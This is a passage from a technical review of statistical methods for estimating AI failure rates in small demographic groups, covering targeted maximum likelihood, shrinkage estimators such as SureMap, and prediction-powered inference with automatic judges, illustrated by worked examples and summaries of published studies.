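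Two of the six authors, Nerissa Nance and Jens Tarp, work at Novo Nordisk, which sponsored LEADER. The company has a commercial interest in evidence that liraglutide works in every group, so a reanalysis by an independent team would be valuable.

Analysts could check this more directly within the trial by taking a large subgroup, such as women, and repeatedly drawing a random sample of 900 while hiding the other women's data. If A-TMLE works as intended, its estimates should be closer than the subgroup-only estimates to the result for all the women. That result is also an estimate, but a much more precise one.

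### Citalopram and children's HIV treatment

In other trials, too, the gain varies with the method and the analysts' assumptions. *Modern Causal Inference Approaches to Improve Power for Subgroup Analysis* (D'Alessandro, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses DECIFER, a trial of the antidepressant citalopram in people with a first episode of schizophrenia. Only 52 patients completed the trial. Of these, 23 had gone at least 18 weeks without treatment for psychosis, and 28 had gone less. To make the estimates for these two subgroups more precise, the analysts borrowed data from 159 patients in another trial, RAISE.

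Among the 23 patients with the longer delay, the citalopram arm scored 1.15 points higher on a depression scale in the simple comparison, with a standard error of 0.81. The seven methods that borrowed information gave estimates from 1.12 to 1.96, with standard errors from 0.58 to 0.97, and four of their intervals excluded zero. The most precise methods matched the precision the simple comparison would have had with nearly twice as many patients, but two methods had larger standard errors than the simple comparison. For the 28 patients with the shorter delay, every method's interval included zero.

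An analyst who ran only one of the seven methods could have reported a clear effect or no clear effect, depending on the method. A study that borrows data should therefore name its method in advance or report results from several.

These methods also assume more than A-TMLE does. They require patients with the same measured features to have the same expected outcome on the same treatment in both trials, and they have no term for any remaining difference. D'Alessandro and colleagues say this assumption is untestable. It was true by construction in their main simulations, which used 100 trial patients and 100 to 900 outside patients. Power rose with the number of outside patients, and coverage mostly stayed near or above 95%, but these simulations could not show what happens when the two sources differ.

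Another of their simulations made some treatments very unlikely for some outside patients. The variance of one standard borrowing estimator rose to 60, compared with 0.46 for the simple difference. Methods designed to limit extreme weights had variances of 0.29 to 0.38, lower than both. The researchers suggest one of these methods, calibrated debiased machine learning, when such problems are a concern, but its 95% intervals were too short and contained the true effect only 83% of the time, compared with 94% for the simple difference.

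In the ODYSSEY trial of HIV treatment, the 85 smaller children alone gave only 20% power to rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in failure rates. With the specialists' weight of 78% on the larger children's data, Turner and colleagues calculated an effective sample of 386 children and a power of 84%. The gain is much larger than in the A-TMLE simulations because it relies on a judgement that the treatment effects are similar in the two groups. If the effects differ, some of the information from the extra 301 effective children does not apply to the smaller children.

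Readers can at least see this judgement in the trial's analysis plan. Before consulting the specialists, the trial team decided to make the borrowed analysis primary only if at least 80% of them chose weights within a range of 30 percentage points. An AI evaluator could adopt a similar rule before looking at a group's failures. A-TMLE chooses its working models from the data, so readers have no equivalent number to question.

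### Rare failures, smaller groups and single rates

The simulations by Qiu and colleagues show that both estimators can work at a realistic trial size when the assignment probabilities are known and the features are informative. They also show that TMLE-PR's standard errors were too large, which an analysis of a single real trial could not have shown. But the results apply to the settings simulated, and AI audits often fall outside them.

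Serious AI failures are often much rarer than the simulated cardiac events, and neither set of simulations covers rates that low. In scenario 1, the subgroup had about 22 events per trial, enough for a tolerable normal approximation. With a failure rate of 1%, the same 197 people would produce about two failures. A given arm would have no failures from the subgroup in about 37% of samples, and neither arm would have any in about 14%. The pooled regression could still use failures among everyone else, but the subgroup's own data could do little to correct the resulting estimate for that group.

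Group size matters separately. No simulated subgroup averaged fewer than 197 people, whereas an audit that combines race, age and sex may have groups of 30 or fewer. The software settings can also become a problem at that size. To avoid extreme weights, the analysts set a minimum for estimated probabilities of

5 / (√n × log n)

where n is the total sample size. For 2,000 people, this is about 1.5%, which is also the share of a group of 30. For people whose features make membership less likely than average, the minimum would override the estimated probability, and A-TMLE's bias correction depends on that probability. A simulation with 30 members in 2,000 would show how much this matters.

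All these studies estimate a difference between two treatments, not a single failure rate. When every output in an audit is graded, TMLE-PR returns the group's observed failure rate, so none of its 23% to 31% reduction in mean squared error would carry over. A-TMLE also gains nothing in that case unless the analyst restricts its working models. To learn how much either method helps with a single rate, researchers would have to simulate an audit with some outputs ungraded, varying the number of graded failures and how well the features predict failure.

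## Experiments that shrink group estimates on AI evaluation data

No published experiment appears to have run TMLE-PR or A-TMLE on AI evaluation data. The nearest work is two papers that apply related methods to other questions. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) uses TMLE to compare the treatment decisions doctors would make with and without a test result. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) derives influence functions for measures of fairness in a dataset. One of these measures is a group's average probability of the outcome, where each member's probability is conditional on their features but not their group. A-TMLE starts from the same pooled rate and then subtracts the borrowing bias. The fairness measure doesn't subtract it, so it largely leaves out any disparity that the features don't explain.

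Researchers have instead tested shrinkage, which moves each group's direct estimate toward an average or a model's prediction.

### Scoring estimators against a known answer

The researchers start with a large graded dataset and treat each group's failure rate in it as the true rate. They then draw many small samples, apply several estimators to each one, and measure how far the estimates are from the true rates.

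Herlihy and colleagues used hospital records of diabetes patients. They trained a simple model on a quarter of the records to predict readmission within 30 days, and treated the other 73,988 admissions as the whole population. They then drew samples of 5,000 admissions from this population, keeping each group's share the same. A group with six patients in the sample, such as Hispanic women over 80, therefore has about 89 admissions in the population.

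The "true" rate for a small group is itself a noisy estimate. With a failure rate of 7%, even 89 cases give a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The experiment treats chance differences between groups as real, so the groups look less alike than they probably are, and shrinkage looks slightly worse than it should. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) left groups with fewer than 40 cases out of the scoring. This removes the noisiest "true" rates, but also the groups for which evaluators most need a better method.

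The design also assumes that every grade is correct and that each sample is random. Real audits can violate both assumptions.

Because these samples are fully graded, TMLE-PR and A-TMLE with a free intercept would match the direct estimate, the baseline that the other methods are meant to improve on. To learn anything new about either estimator, researchers would have to hide some of the grades or compare two randomly assigned versions of a model.

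### Shrinking the 7% estimate

The simplest form of shrinkage uses two formulas:

shrunken estimate = average + weight × (direct estimate − average)

weight = V / (V + squared standard error)

V is the variance of true failure rates across groups. When groups differ a lot and the direct estimate is precise, the weight is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. The weight falls toward 0 as groups become more alike and the direct estimate becomes noisier. Herlihy and colleagues derive these formulas by assuming that each group's true rate is drawn from a normal distribution and that the direct estimate adds normally distributed noise.

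In the running example, the direct estimate is 7.0% with a standard error of 1.8 points, and the average is 3.1%. The shrunken estimate depends on how much the true rates vary between groups.

| Standard deviation of true rates (points) | Weight on the direct estimate | Shrunken estimate | Typical error over all such groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 4.0% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 5.2% | 1.3 |
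| 4 | 0.83 | 6.3% | 1.6 |

Empirical Bayes methods estimate V from the groups in the audit. The direct estimates vary both because the true rates differ and because of chance, so the analyst subtracts the variance due to chance from the observed variance. The older James–Stein estimator skips this step and moves every group's estimate the same proportion of the way toward the average. With enough groups, it provably lowers the total squared error over all groups, whatever the true rates are. But estimates for small groups are noisier and should move further, and empirical Bayes allows this.

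The gain is largest for the smallest groups. Suppose the hospital model refers 20% of patients to extra care, as in Herlihy and colleagues' experiment, and the true referral rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (an assumed figure).

| Patients in the group | Typical error, direct (points) | Typical error, shrunken (points) | Weight on the direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
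| 6 | 16.3 | 4.8 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 0.28 |
| 620 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.91 |

For the group of six, shrinkage cuts the typical error by 70%. But ignoring those six patients and reporting the average would do almost as well, with a typical error of 5.0 points. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from assuming that the group resembles the others.

### Structured regression

Shrinkage can also use what groups have in common. Miller and colleagues published a forerunner of this approach, called model-based metrics, in 2021. The method models the scores an AI system gives, such as a patient's risk of readmission, and calculates failure rates from the modelled scores. It works only for systems that produce scores, so it can't directly evaluate a speech recognizer or a chatbot.

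Herlihy and colleagues model the failure rate itself. Their structured regression predicts each group's rate from

- its race, age band and sex, taken separately
- an indicator for the exact combination, such as Hispanic women over 80
- averages of explanatory features, such as the number of hospital visits in the previous year

The indicators for exact combinations let the regression reproduce any set of group rates, and a lasso penalty on the coefficients limits how closely it fits the observed ones. With no penalty, the regression returns the direct estimates, and with a very large penalty, it gives every group the same rate. In between, the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 also uses data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80.

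The analyst chooses the penalty by tenfold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression on nine tenths of the data and testing it on the remaining tenth. Each group's weight is proportional to the precision of its direct estimate. In the diabetes data, this weighting made about the same penalty best for small and large groups.

The method also needs a standard error for each group, which is hard to estimate from six patients. Herlihy and colleagues assume that all groups have the same variance per case and estimate it from all groups together. A group of six with no failures then gets a wide interval rather than a zero-width one. The assumption is less accurate when failure rates differ, because a higher rate usually means more variance. In the running example, the shared variance would give the small group a standard error of 1.2 points instead of 1.8.

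Herlihy and colleagues compared the methods on six measures, including the share of patients referred to extra care and the false negative rate. Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes were all much more accurate than the direct estimates and model-based metrics. The improvement was largest in groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best, but the paper shows this only in charts and gives no percentage. The three methods performed similarly, which suggests that most of the gain came from shrinkage itself rather than from the additional features.

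Structured regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the direct intervals, and their coverage was close to the intended level. For a single group, an interval that stays valid however much the group differs can be at most about 15% shorter. The reduction here can be larger because Herlihy and colleagues averaged coverage over all 32 groups, so intervals that cover typical groups too often can make up for intervals that miss unusual ones. They drew only 20 samples, too few to check coverage for any one group. Model-based metrics gave the narrowest intervals, but these missed the true value far too often.

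Herlihy and colleagues also reanalysed tests of speech recognition by Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. The data contain 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers, and a system that misunderstands one of a speaker's clips is likely to misunderstand others. When they averaged each speaker's clips first, the intervals became much wider and the regression shrank the estimates more. Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and the regression pulled both toward the middle. Nobody knows the true error rates, so nobody can check whether the shrinkage made the estimates more accurate.

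### SureMap

Khodak and colleagues, two of whom also worked on structured regression, replace the lasso with an explicit assumption about how group rates vary. With two attributes, the model is

group's rate = default + shared shift + effect of sex + effect of age + effect of the exact combination

SureMap models each effect as a random draw from a normal distribution, and the variances determine how much it borrows across groups. Every group keeps its direct estimate if the effects of exact combinations have a very large variance, and gets the pooled rate if only the shared shift varies. A large variance for age makes SureMap pool mainly among people of the same age.

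Khodak and colleagues choose the variances with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates an estimator's error without knowing the truth. A simplified version with groups of equal size shows how it works. Let w be the weight on the direct estimates, and let z be a group's distance from the average in standard errors. The estimated total error, in squared standard errors, is the sum over groups of

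(1 − w)² × z² − 1 + 2w

The first term grows as shrinkage moves the estimates away from the data, and the last grows as they follow the data's noise more closely. The total is smallest when

1 − w = number of groups / sum of z²

Suppose the other 9,800 conversations in the running example come from 49 groups of 200. With the shared standard error of 1.2 points, the small group is 3.2 standard errors above the average, so its z² is about 10.3. Its estimate also depends on the other groups' z², even though its own 14 failures stay the same. If the other groups' z² averages 1.2, little more than chance would produce, the best weight on the small group's own rate is 0.28 and its estimate falls from 7.0% to 4.2%. If their z² averages 4, the best weight is 0.76 and the estimate is about 6%.

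The SureMap paper tested its method on two tasks, each with a single dataset and groups defined by race, sex and age. One used about 100,000 diabetes records. In the other, the language model Llama 3 70B predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. In both, SureMap was more accurate than the direct estimates, full pooling, a James–Stein estimator and structured regression, and the improvement was largest for groups with little data. On a third task, speech recognition by age and sex, it did about as well as James–Stein. Full pooling was best only when data were extremely scarce, and it did poorly on small groups. As in the earlier paper, the gains for small groups appear in charts without percentages.

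When many companies buy the same AI model and test it on their own users, SureMap can combine their group averages without sharing individual records. Khodak and colleagues imitated this by training an income model on Californian data and evaluating it in 50 other states and territories. Compared with direct estimates from a tenth of the data, borrowing across states halved the average error in a typical state and increased it in only two. In a speech recognition test with 20 artificial customers, the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for each. These figures average over all groups, so they don't give the gain for the smallest ones.

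With data from even one additional customer, SureMap outperformed every method that used a single dataset. Most of its gain came from the shared shift and the effects of single attributes, while the effects of pairs of attributes added little. This is encouraging for evaluators with many intersecting groups, but SureMap does best where the harms associated with each attribute mostly add up. If a system fails badly only for older women, and not for women or older people in general, SureMap will pull the estimate for older women toward the simpler additive pattern unless there is enough data on them to outweigh it.

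### Hierarchical models in government evaluations

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK government's AI Security Institute that apply similar methods to tests of AI capabilities. A hierarchical model treats related quantities, such as an AI system's success rates on several coding tests, as draws from a common distribution and shrinks each estimate toward the others. This is called partial pooling. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which can be all that is available when a single run of a difficult agent task costs hundreds of dollars.

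In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved an estimated 47% of coding tasks and 84% of reasoning tasks, with 95% intervals of 44% to 49% and 83% to 85%. The ordinary formula gives nearly the same intervals because both groups are large, with 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The example shows how to use the framework, but not how much partial pooling helps a small group.

The groups in HiBayES are tests, subject areas and AI models, not demographic groups. An auditor could substitute demographic groups but should not copy the settings. In the example above, the standard deviation between subject areas has a prior concentrated near zero, with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. Thousands of test items can override this prior. At a failure rate of about 3%, however, a standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to only 0.3 percentage points between groups, and shrinkage of that strength would lower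 the small group's estimate from 7.0% to 3.2%.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as guidance, numbered AI 800-3, in February 2026. Accuracy on all similar questions is more uncertain because a different set of questions would have given a different result. The same distinction applies when auditors choose between reporting the failure rate in logged conversations and the rate to expect in future ones.

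Keller and colleagues show how to estimate the second kind of accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which treat the difficulty of each question as a random draw. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that the mixed models gave more precise estimates than simple averages. This precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, the analysis can also reveal differences between subjects, tasks and languages, but the summary does not mention demographic groups. Language is the closest of these to a demographic category, but a test in Swahili measures how well a model handles Swahili questions, not how well it serves Swahili speakers, who may ask about other things or write in English.

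*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) extends this approach to repeated attempts, using five attempts at each of 3,600 science questions to predict success over 60 attempts. Pooling across questions reduced the average error from 13.7 to 1.4 points, but the standard estimates were more accurate when there were enough attempts to calculate the measure directly. The model pools over questions or prompts and doesn't address demographic groups. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) combines shrinkage with predictions for ungraded outputs.

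### Does shrinkage hide the worst disparities?

Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that SureMap's estimates are biased "towards *less disparity*" and could make a system look fairer than it is. The same is true of every method that shrinks groups' estimates toward each other. Shrinking lowers the average error across groups, but it may make the estimate less accurate for a group that the AI serves unusually badly.

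Suppose true failure rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the small group's true rate is 7%. The formula gives the group's direct estimate a weight of 0.24, so the shrunken estimate averages about 4.0%. Its typical error is 3.0 points, compared with 1.8 for the direct estimate. Over all groups of this size, shrinkage halves the typical error. It increases the error only for the roughly 2% of groups whose true rates differ from the average by more than about 2.3 points. Half of those are groups for which the AI fails unusually often, and finding such groups is the main purpose of an audit.

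If the company investigated every group whose estimate was above 5%, it would investigate this group in more than 80% of samples using the direct estimate, and in about 1% using the shrunken estimate.

SureMap's tuning weights each group's squared error by the group's size, so a 3-point error in a group of 20 counts a tenth as much as the same error in a group of 200. This makes statistical sense because small groups have noisier data, but it also makes errors in small groups harder to see. A company could choose settings that perform well by this measure and still get a badly wrong estimate for a small group.

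Defenders of shrinkage reply that direct estimates exaggerate disparities. In the formula's model, the variance of the direct estimates is the variance of the true rates plus the variance from chance. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and the direct estimates have a standard error of 1.8 points, the standard deviation of the direct estimates is 2.1 points, about twice as large. Luettgau and colleagues similarly say that, in AI evaluations, models without partial pooling tend to overestimate effects.

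Groups with the same true failure rate can have very different observed rates by chance. Suppose the true rate is 3% in all 50 groups of 200. On average, the highest observed rate would be 6.0% and the lowest 0.7%, and about two groups would exceed 5%. In roughly one audit in seven, at least one group would have 14 or more failures, so an evaluator looking for the worst group could find the running example's 7% even though the true rates are equal.

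*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) uses data on more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to measure where two prediction models disagree about the same patients, not how often they fail. A small subgroup defined by age and heart disease had a high estimate, but it was too uncertain to make the subgroup a priority. Only the broader group of heart patients had enough data for a clear result.

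The reply holds for groups that evaluators pick because their results look bad, but it is much weaker for a group they named before seeing the data. The direct estimate for that group is roughly as likely to be too low as too high. If the group's true failure rate were 3%, the chance of 14 or more failures would be only about 0.3%. So 14 failures are strong evidence of a rate above 3% if evaluators chose the group beforehand, but weak evidence if they picked it as the worst of 50.

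### An average over groups or one named group

Shrinkage estimators such as James–Stein and SureMap are designed to lower the average error across many groups, even if the error grows for some of them. Qiu and colleagues designed TMLE-PR and A-TMLE for one named subgroup. The targeting step removes bias in that subgroup's estimate, even if this makes the predictions for other groups worse. A-TMLE removes this bias less reliably if its working model leaves out a difference that matters for that subgroup.

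Khodak and colleagues urge evaluators to look at intervals as well as estimates, but shrinkage intervals may be correct only on average across groups. If the standard deviation between groups is 1 percentage point, the empirical Bayes interval for the running example runs from 2.3% to 5.7%. Such intervals contain the true rate for about 95% of groups if the assumed distribution is right, but almost never for a group whose true rate is 7%. The direct interval of 3.5% to 10.5% is much wider, but its coverage doesn't depend on the other groups' failure rates.

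An evaluator ranking 50 groups to decide where to collect more data should therefore prefer shrunken estimates. With direct estimates, much of the effort would go to groups whose failure rates look high by chance. If the evaluator has to report on one group named in advance, the report should lead with that group's direct estimate.

SureMap can ease the conflict when it has data from several customers, because its default for a group then comes partly from that group's results elsewhere. If the AI fails older women more often in most states, the estimate for older women in a new state moves toward that higher rate as well as toward the average for everyone. Evaluators could then gain precision without assuming that the AI serves older women as well as other people, but they would still miss a problem that exists only in the new state.

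## Audits in which only some outputs are graded

A company that monitors a deployed chatbot already has the conversations, so most of the cost of an audit is paying people to grade them. Automatic grading is far cheaper. Kawano and colleagues used a small language model, gpt-5-nano, to score 68,371 chatbot responses for about six dollars. Researchers call such a model an automatic judge, and its scores can be wrong. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the judge's scores over all cases and corrects that average using human grades for a random sample.

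### Correcting an automatic judge

For each group, the evaluators calculate

estimate = (average judge score over all cases) + (average of human grade minus judge score over the graded cases)

In the running example, the automatic checker flags 320 of the group's 4,000 logged conversations, so the first term is 8.0%. In the random sample of 200 that people graded, the graders find 14 failures and the checker flags 18, so the second term is (14 − 18)/200, or −2.0 points. The estimate is therefore 6.0%, compared with a direct estimate of 14/200, or 7.0%.

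Because the graded sample is random, the checker's errors are about as common in it as in the full log, so the correction removes their effect on average, however bad the checker is. But a bad checker makes the estimate noisier. The direct estimate of the failure rate among the 4,000 logged conversations has a standard error of 1.76 points. Using this checker reduces it to 1.4, but a checker that flagged 8% of conversations at random would raise it to 2.6.

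Tuning λ, the multiplier on the judge's scores, guards against this. When those scores are yes-or-no, the best λ is the failure rate among flagged conversations (12 of 18) minus the rate among the rest (2 of 182), or 0.66. The estimated failure rate is then 6.3%, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points.

TMLE gave 6.4% on the same data, and it has the same structure as prediction-powered inference. Both average a prediction over all the group's cases and correct it with the residuals from the graded ones. TMLE makes the correction inside the regression, while prediction-powered inference adds it at the end. In both, random grading takes the place of the random assignment of treatment in a trial and protects the estimate when the predictions are wrong.

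The two can differ when failures are rare. If people had found no failures among the 200, the untuned estimate would have been 8.0% − 9.0%, or −1.0%, which is impossible. TMLE works with log-odds, so its estimate can't go below zero. But its estimate and standard error would both have been practically zero, which is no more useful.

### Learning the judge's errors from other groups

Forty human grades are too few to estimate in detail how a judge's scores relate to human grades, so Emmenegger and colleagues learn this relationship from other tasks or groups. They use the graded cases from every task except the target to fit a curve that converts a judge score into an expected human grade. They fit it with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. They then convert the judge's scores for all the target's cases, average the results, and correct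 that average with the target's own human grades, as before.

Simpler kinds of sharing between groups don't help. Suppose the judge's scores are 3 points too high in the other groups, and the analyst subtracts 3 points from every score in the target group. The first term of the estimate falls by 3 points and the correction rises by 3 points, so the estimate stays the same. Rescaling the scores doesn't help either if the analyst tunes λ, because λ already rescales them. Emmenegger and colleagues prove this in general. With the best λ, the variance depends on the judge only through the correlation between its scores and the human grades, which doesn't change when the scores are shifted or rescaled.

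Recalibration can therefore beat the tuned single-group method in large samples only if the relationship is curved. Suppose a judge scores the group's conversations from 0 to 2, with these invented results.

| Judge's score | Share of conversations | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 68% |

Conversations with a score of 1 fail only slightly more often than those with a score of 0, but those with a score of 2 usually fail. A straight line fits this pattern badly and explains about 31% of the variance in failures, while the right curve explains about 50%. With 200 of 4,000 conversations graded, the standard error is 1.76 points for the direct estimate, 1.47 with tuning alone and 1.25 with the curve.

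The other groups' curve has to be similar in shape to this group's, but it can be at a different level. If the other groups' failure rates at the three scores were 1%, 1.5% and 40%, their curve would have nearly the same shape as this group's. Tuning and the correction would handle the remaining difference, and this group would keep almost the whole gain.

The theorem also means that recalibration adds nothing in large samples when the judge outputs only yes or no, as the checker in the running example does, because two points always lie on a straight line. To benefit from recalibration, evaluators would need a judge that scores outputs on a finer scale.

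### The election audit

Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on language models' answers about the 2024 US presidential election, from a dataset collected by Cen and colleagues. They wanted to know whether a model changes the substance of its answer when the user mentions a race or a party. They used 186 questions and three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each question appeared either alone or after a sentence such as "I am Black" or "I am a Republican".

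Each task compares one model's answers under two versions of the prompt. The six racial identities and the plain question make 21 pairs of versions, and the two parties and the plain question make 3, so there are 72 tasks across the three models. For each task, people graded 40 of the 186 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, including facts, tone and framing. Grades ran from 0 (very dissimilar) to 1 (very similar), and the final grade was normally the average of five people's grades. In total, 5,760 participants made about 14,400 judgements. The judge, gpt-5-mini, scored every pair of answers.

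The recalibrated method gave the narrowest intervals, ahead of ordinary prediction-powered inference. The paper shows the widths only in a chart, so it is hard to say how much narrower they are. Nobody knows the true averages, so these data can't show whether the narrower intervals contain the true values as often as they should.

To check that, Emmenegger and colleagues ran a second test that used gpt-5-mini's scores in place of human grades and the older gpt-4o-mini as the judge. They drew 100 random graded samples per task. Recalibration on other tasks again had the smallest errors and the narrowest intervals. A method that learned the curve from the target's own grades did worse, because it had to use half of its 20 to 40 grades to fit the curve and the other half for the correction. This test may make recalibration look better than human grading would, since two models from the same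 developer may disagree in more regular ways than a model and a person do.

With so few grades, every method that tuned λ had intervals that were too short. These methods used the same grades to choose λ and to measure the remaining error, so the error looked smaller than it was. Fixing λ at 1 improved coverage and, once the judge was recalibrated, hardly increased the mean squared error, so Emmenegger and colleagues fixed λ at 1 in the human study too.

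If the tasks differ too much, a shared curve fits none of them well. In a simulation with widely varying curves, the estimates stayed unbiased but their errors grew. A second version of the method mixes the shared curve with one fitted to the target's own grades, using the mix that correlates best with those grades. It did better when the tasks varied a lot, but needed more grades per task to work well.

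### How close this comes to TMLE-PR

This method appears to be the closest counterpart to TMLE-PR in published work on AI evaluation. Both methods learn their predictions mainly from cases outside the group and correct them using only the group's own cases, so bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

TMLE-PR makes its predictions with a regression that includes the group's own cases and can use any number of features. Emmenegger and colleagues instead predict from a curve that uses only the judge's score, and they fit it without the target's grades. Leaving those grades out helps when grades are scarce, because the curve can't overfit the cases later used to correct it.

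The election audit provides limited evidence about demographic groups. All the tasks use the same 186 questions and the same pool of annotators, and researchers wrote the "I am Black" statements that precede the questions. A shared curve is likely to work well under these conditions. Real users from different groups ask different questions in different words, and a judge may misread some of them more than others. The outcome was also an average similarity score, so the audit doesn't show how much recalibration would help estimate a failure rate of a few percent.

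### Two health audits without borrowing

Gao and Gronsbell used their method, Infairness, to audit a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries. The data covered 872 labeled and 28,766 unlabeled intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. For each racial group, they fitted a separate model to predict the true diagnosis from the audited model's score and decision, with age, sex, marital status and insurance type available as extra predictors. They then averaged over the unlabeled patients.

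The audit compared White patients (73%) with all other patients (27%). It found no significant difference in the share of ill patients the model detected or in its false positive rate. The variance of both comparisons was at least 43.5% lower than with labeled patients alone. The auditors would have needed about 670 more labels to get the same precision from labels alone, which could have taken experts more than 100 hours at up to ten minutes per summary. A second audit, of a chest X-ray classifier, also gained precision.

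Their simulations show that an audit can be badly wrong when its predictions aren't properly corrected. An older method converts the audited model's scores into probabilities with a fixed formula. With 400 labeled and 20,000 unlabeled cases, its estimates were very precise when the formula was right. In a scenario where the formula was wrong, the method substantially underestimated the gap between the groups, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, coverage fell below 40% because the extra labels narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. Infairness kept coverage close to 95% in the same scenario.

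Infairness fits a separate model for each group, so every group needs enough labels. Combining all the patients who weren't White gave the smaller group roughly 235 labeled patients, but also hid any differences among them. An auditor who wanted separate results for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients might have only a few dozen labels for some groups. It would then make sense to learn the predictions from all groups together and correct them within each group, as TMLE-PR does.

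### Small area estimation

Survey statisticians have long faced a similar problem when officials want an estimate for a town but a national survey may include only a handful of its households. They developed methods for this called small area estimation. Kawano and colleagues adapt the best-known one, which Fay and Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places.

Their method, prediction-powered smoothing, has two stages. The first calculates a tuned prediction-powered estimate for each domain (a category that the evaluators report on separately), using the same λ for all domains. The second fits a regression across domains to predict each domain's result from features such as its average judge score, then shrinks each estimate toward its prediction.

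In the running example, the first-stage estimate of the small group's failure rate is 6.3%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Suppose a regression across groups predicts 4.5% for a group with this many flagged conversations, and true rates typically differ from such predictions by 1 point. The group's own estimate then gets a weight of 0.41, and the combined estimate is 5.3%. Ordinary shrinkage of the direct estimate toward the overall average gave 4.0% under a similar assumption. Smoothing hides less of the disparity here because the judge's scores already indicate a high failure rate. It would hide more if the judge tended to miss the kind of failures this group has.

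Kawano and colleagues first tested the method on 9,324 benchmark questions from 34 task types. They estimated how often the language model phi-4 answered correctly by grading its answers to 10% of the questions, or about 27 per task type. The predictors were older models' results on the same questions. The table shows the typical error in percentage points over 100 random samples for a weak predictor (whether one small model answered correctly) and a strong one (the share of about 2,200 older models that answered correctly).

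| Method | Weak predictor | Strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Direct estimate shrunk toward the overall average | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Smoothing that also groups task types by benchmark | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Shrinking toward the overall average barely helped. Most of the improvement came from the second-stage regression, especially when it used the strong predictor. The best result, 5.9 points, was close to the 5.6 points from direct estimates with twice as many graded questions.

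The second test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. Kawano and colleagues divided the responses into 63 domains, one for each combination of 21 models and 3 types of conversation, and sampled about 108 ratings per domain. The judge predicted domain averages well (a correlation of 0.93) but individual ratings poorly (0.40), so it hardly improved the first stage, where the typical error fell from 2.5 to 2.4 rating points. Adding response features and smoothing reduced the error to 1.5. In the quarter of domains with the least precise direct estimates, the average width of the 95% intervals fell from 15 points to 7.

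Part of that gain may not carry over to other audits, because one of the added features was closely related to the grade, and few deployment logs contain anything similar. The feature recorded whether the participant had preferred the response to the alternatives. Preferred responses averaged 82 points, compared with 54 for the rest.

### Checking the smoothed estimates

Smoothing introduces bias, so evaluators can't judge a smoothed estimate by its standard error alone. Kawano and colleagues developed a check that uses only the graded sample. They split each domain's grades into five parts, fit each candidate method on four, and compare its estimate with the direct estimate from the fifth.

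The raw comparison makes every method look worse than it is. With 108 ratings in a domain, the held-out part contains only about 22, so much of the disagreement comes from noise in the held-out average. The first correction subtracts this noise. The second adjusts for error shared by all five parts. If the whole sample happens to contain too many satisfied users, each part tends to as well, which favours methods whose estimates stay close to the direct estimate. Kawano and colleagues remove this advantage by calculating how strongly each method's estimate moves with the direct estimate.

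In repeated samples from PRISM, the corrected check chose among seven candidates about as well as splitting the same number of grades evenly between fitting and testing. Its advantage was in estimating how accurate the chosen method was. It overstated the typical error by 7% on average, while the uncorrected check's estimate was four times the true figure.

An evaluator could use this check to decide whether to smooth at all. But the PRISM version weights each domain by its share of traffic, so a group with 2% of the conversations has little influence on the choice. A method can therefore pass easily and still be wrong for that group. The group's own score would be more relevant, but it would be much noisier.

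### How few grades are enough

The coverage results suggest that a few dozen grades per group can be enough for reliable intervals when outcomes are not rare, provided the estimator also draws on data from other groups. In the benchmark test, with about 27 grades per task type, the intervals of every method in the table contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time. That is an average over task types, so the smoothed intervals, like other shrinkage intervals, could contain the true value much less often for an unusual group. Emmenegger and colleagues had similar numbers of grades but found lower coverage when they tuned λ separately for each task. The shared λ in the benchmark test probably explains part of the difference, although the data and outcomes also differed. Sharing λ has no benefit in large samples, but in small ones it avoids choosing λ from the same few grades used to measure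 the error.

Using a judge's scores can also make estimates less accurate when human grades are scarce. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how accuracy varies with features such as a question's difficulty or length, using eight benchmarks of 500 questions. With only 50 graded questions per benchmark, four of the ten existing or simplified methods tested had larger errors than estimates from the human grades alone. One that relied on the judge's raw score had a mean squared error about 70% larger.

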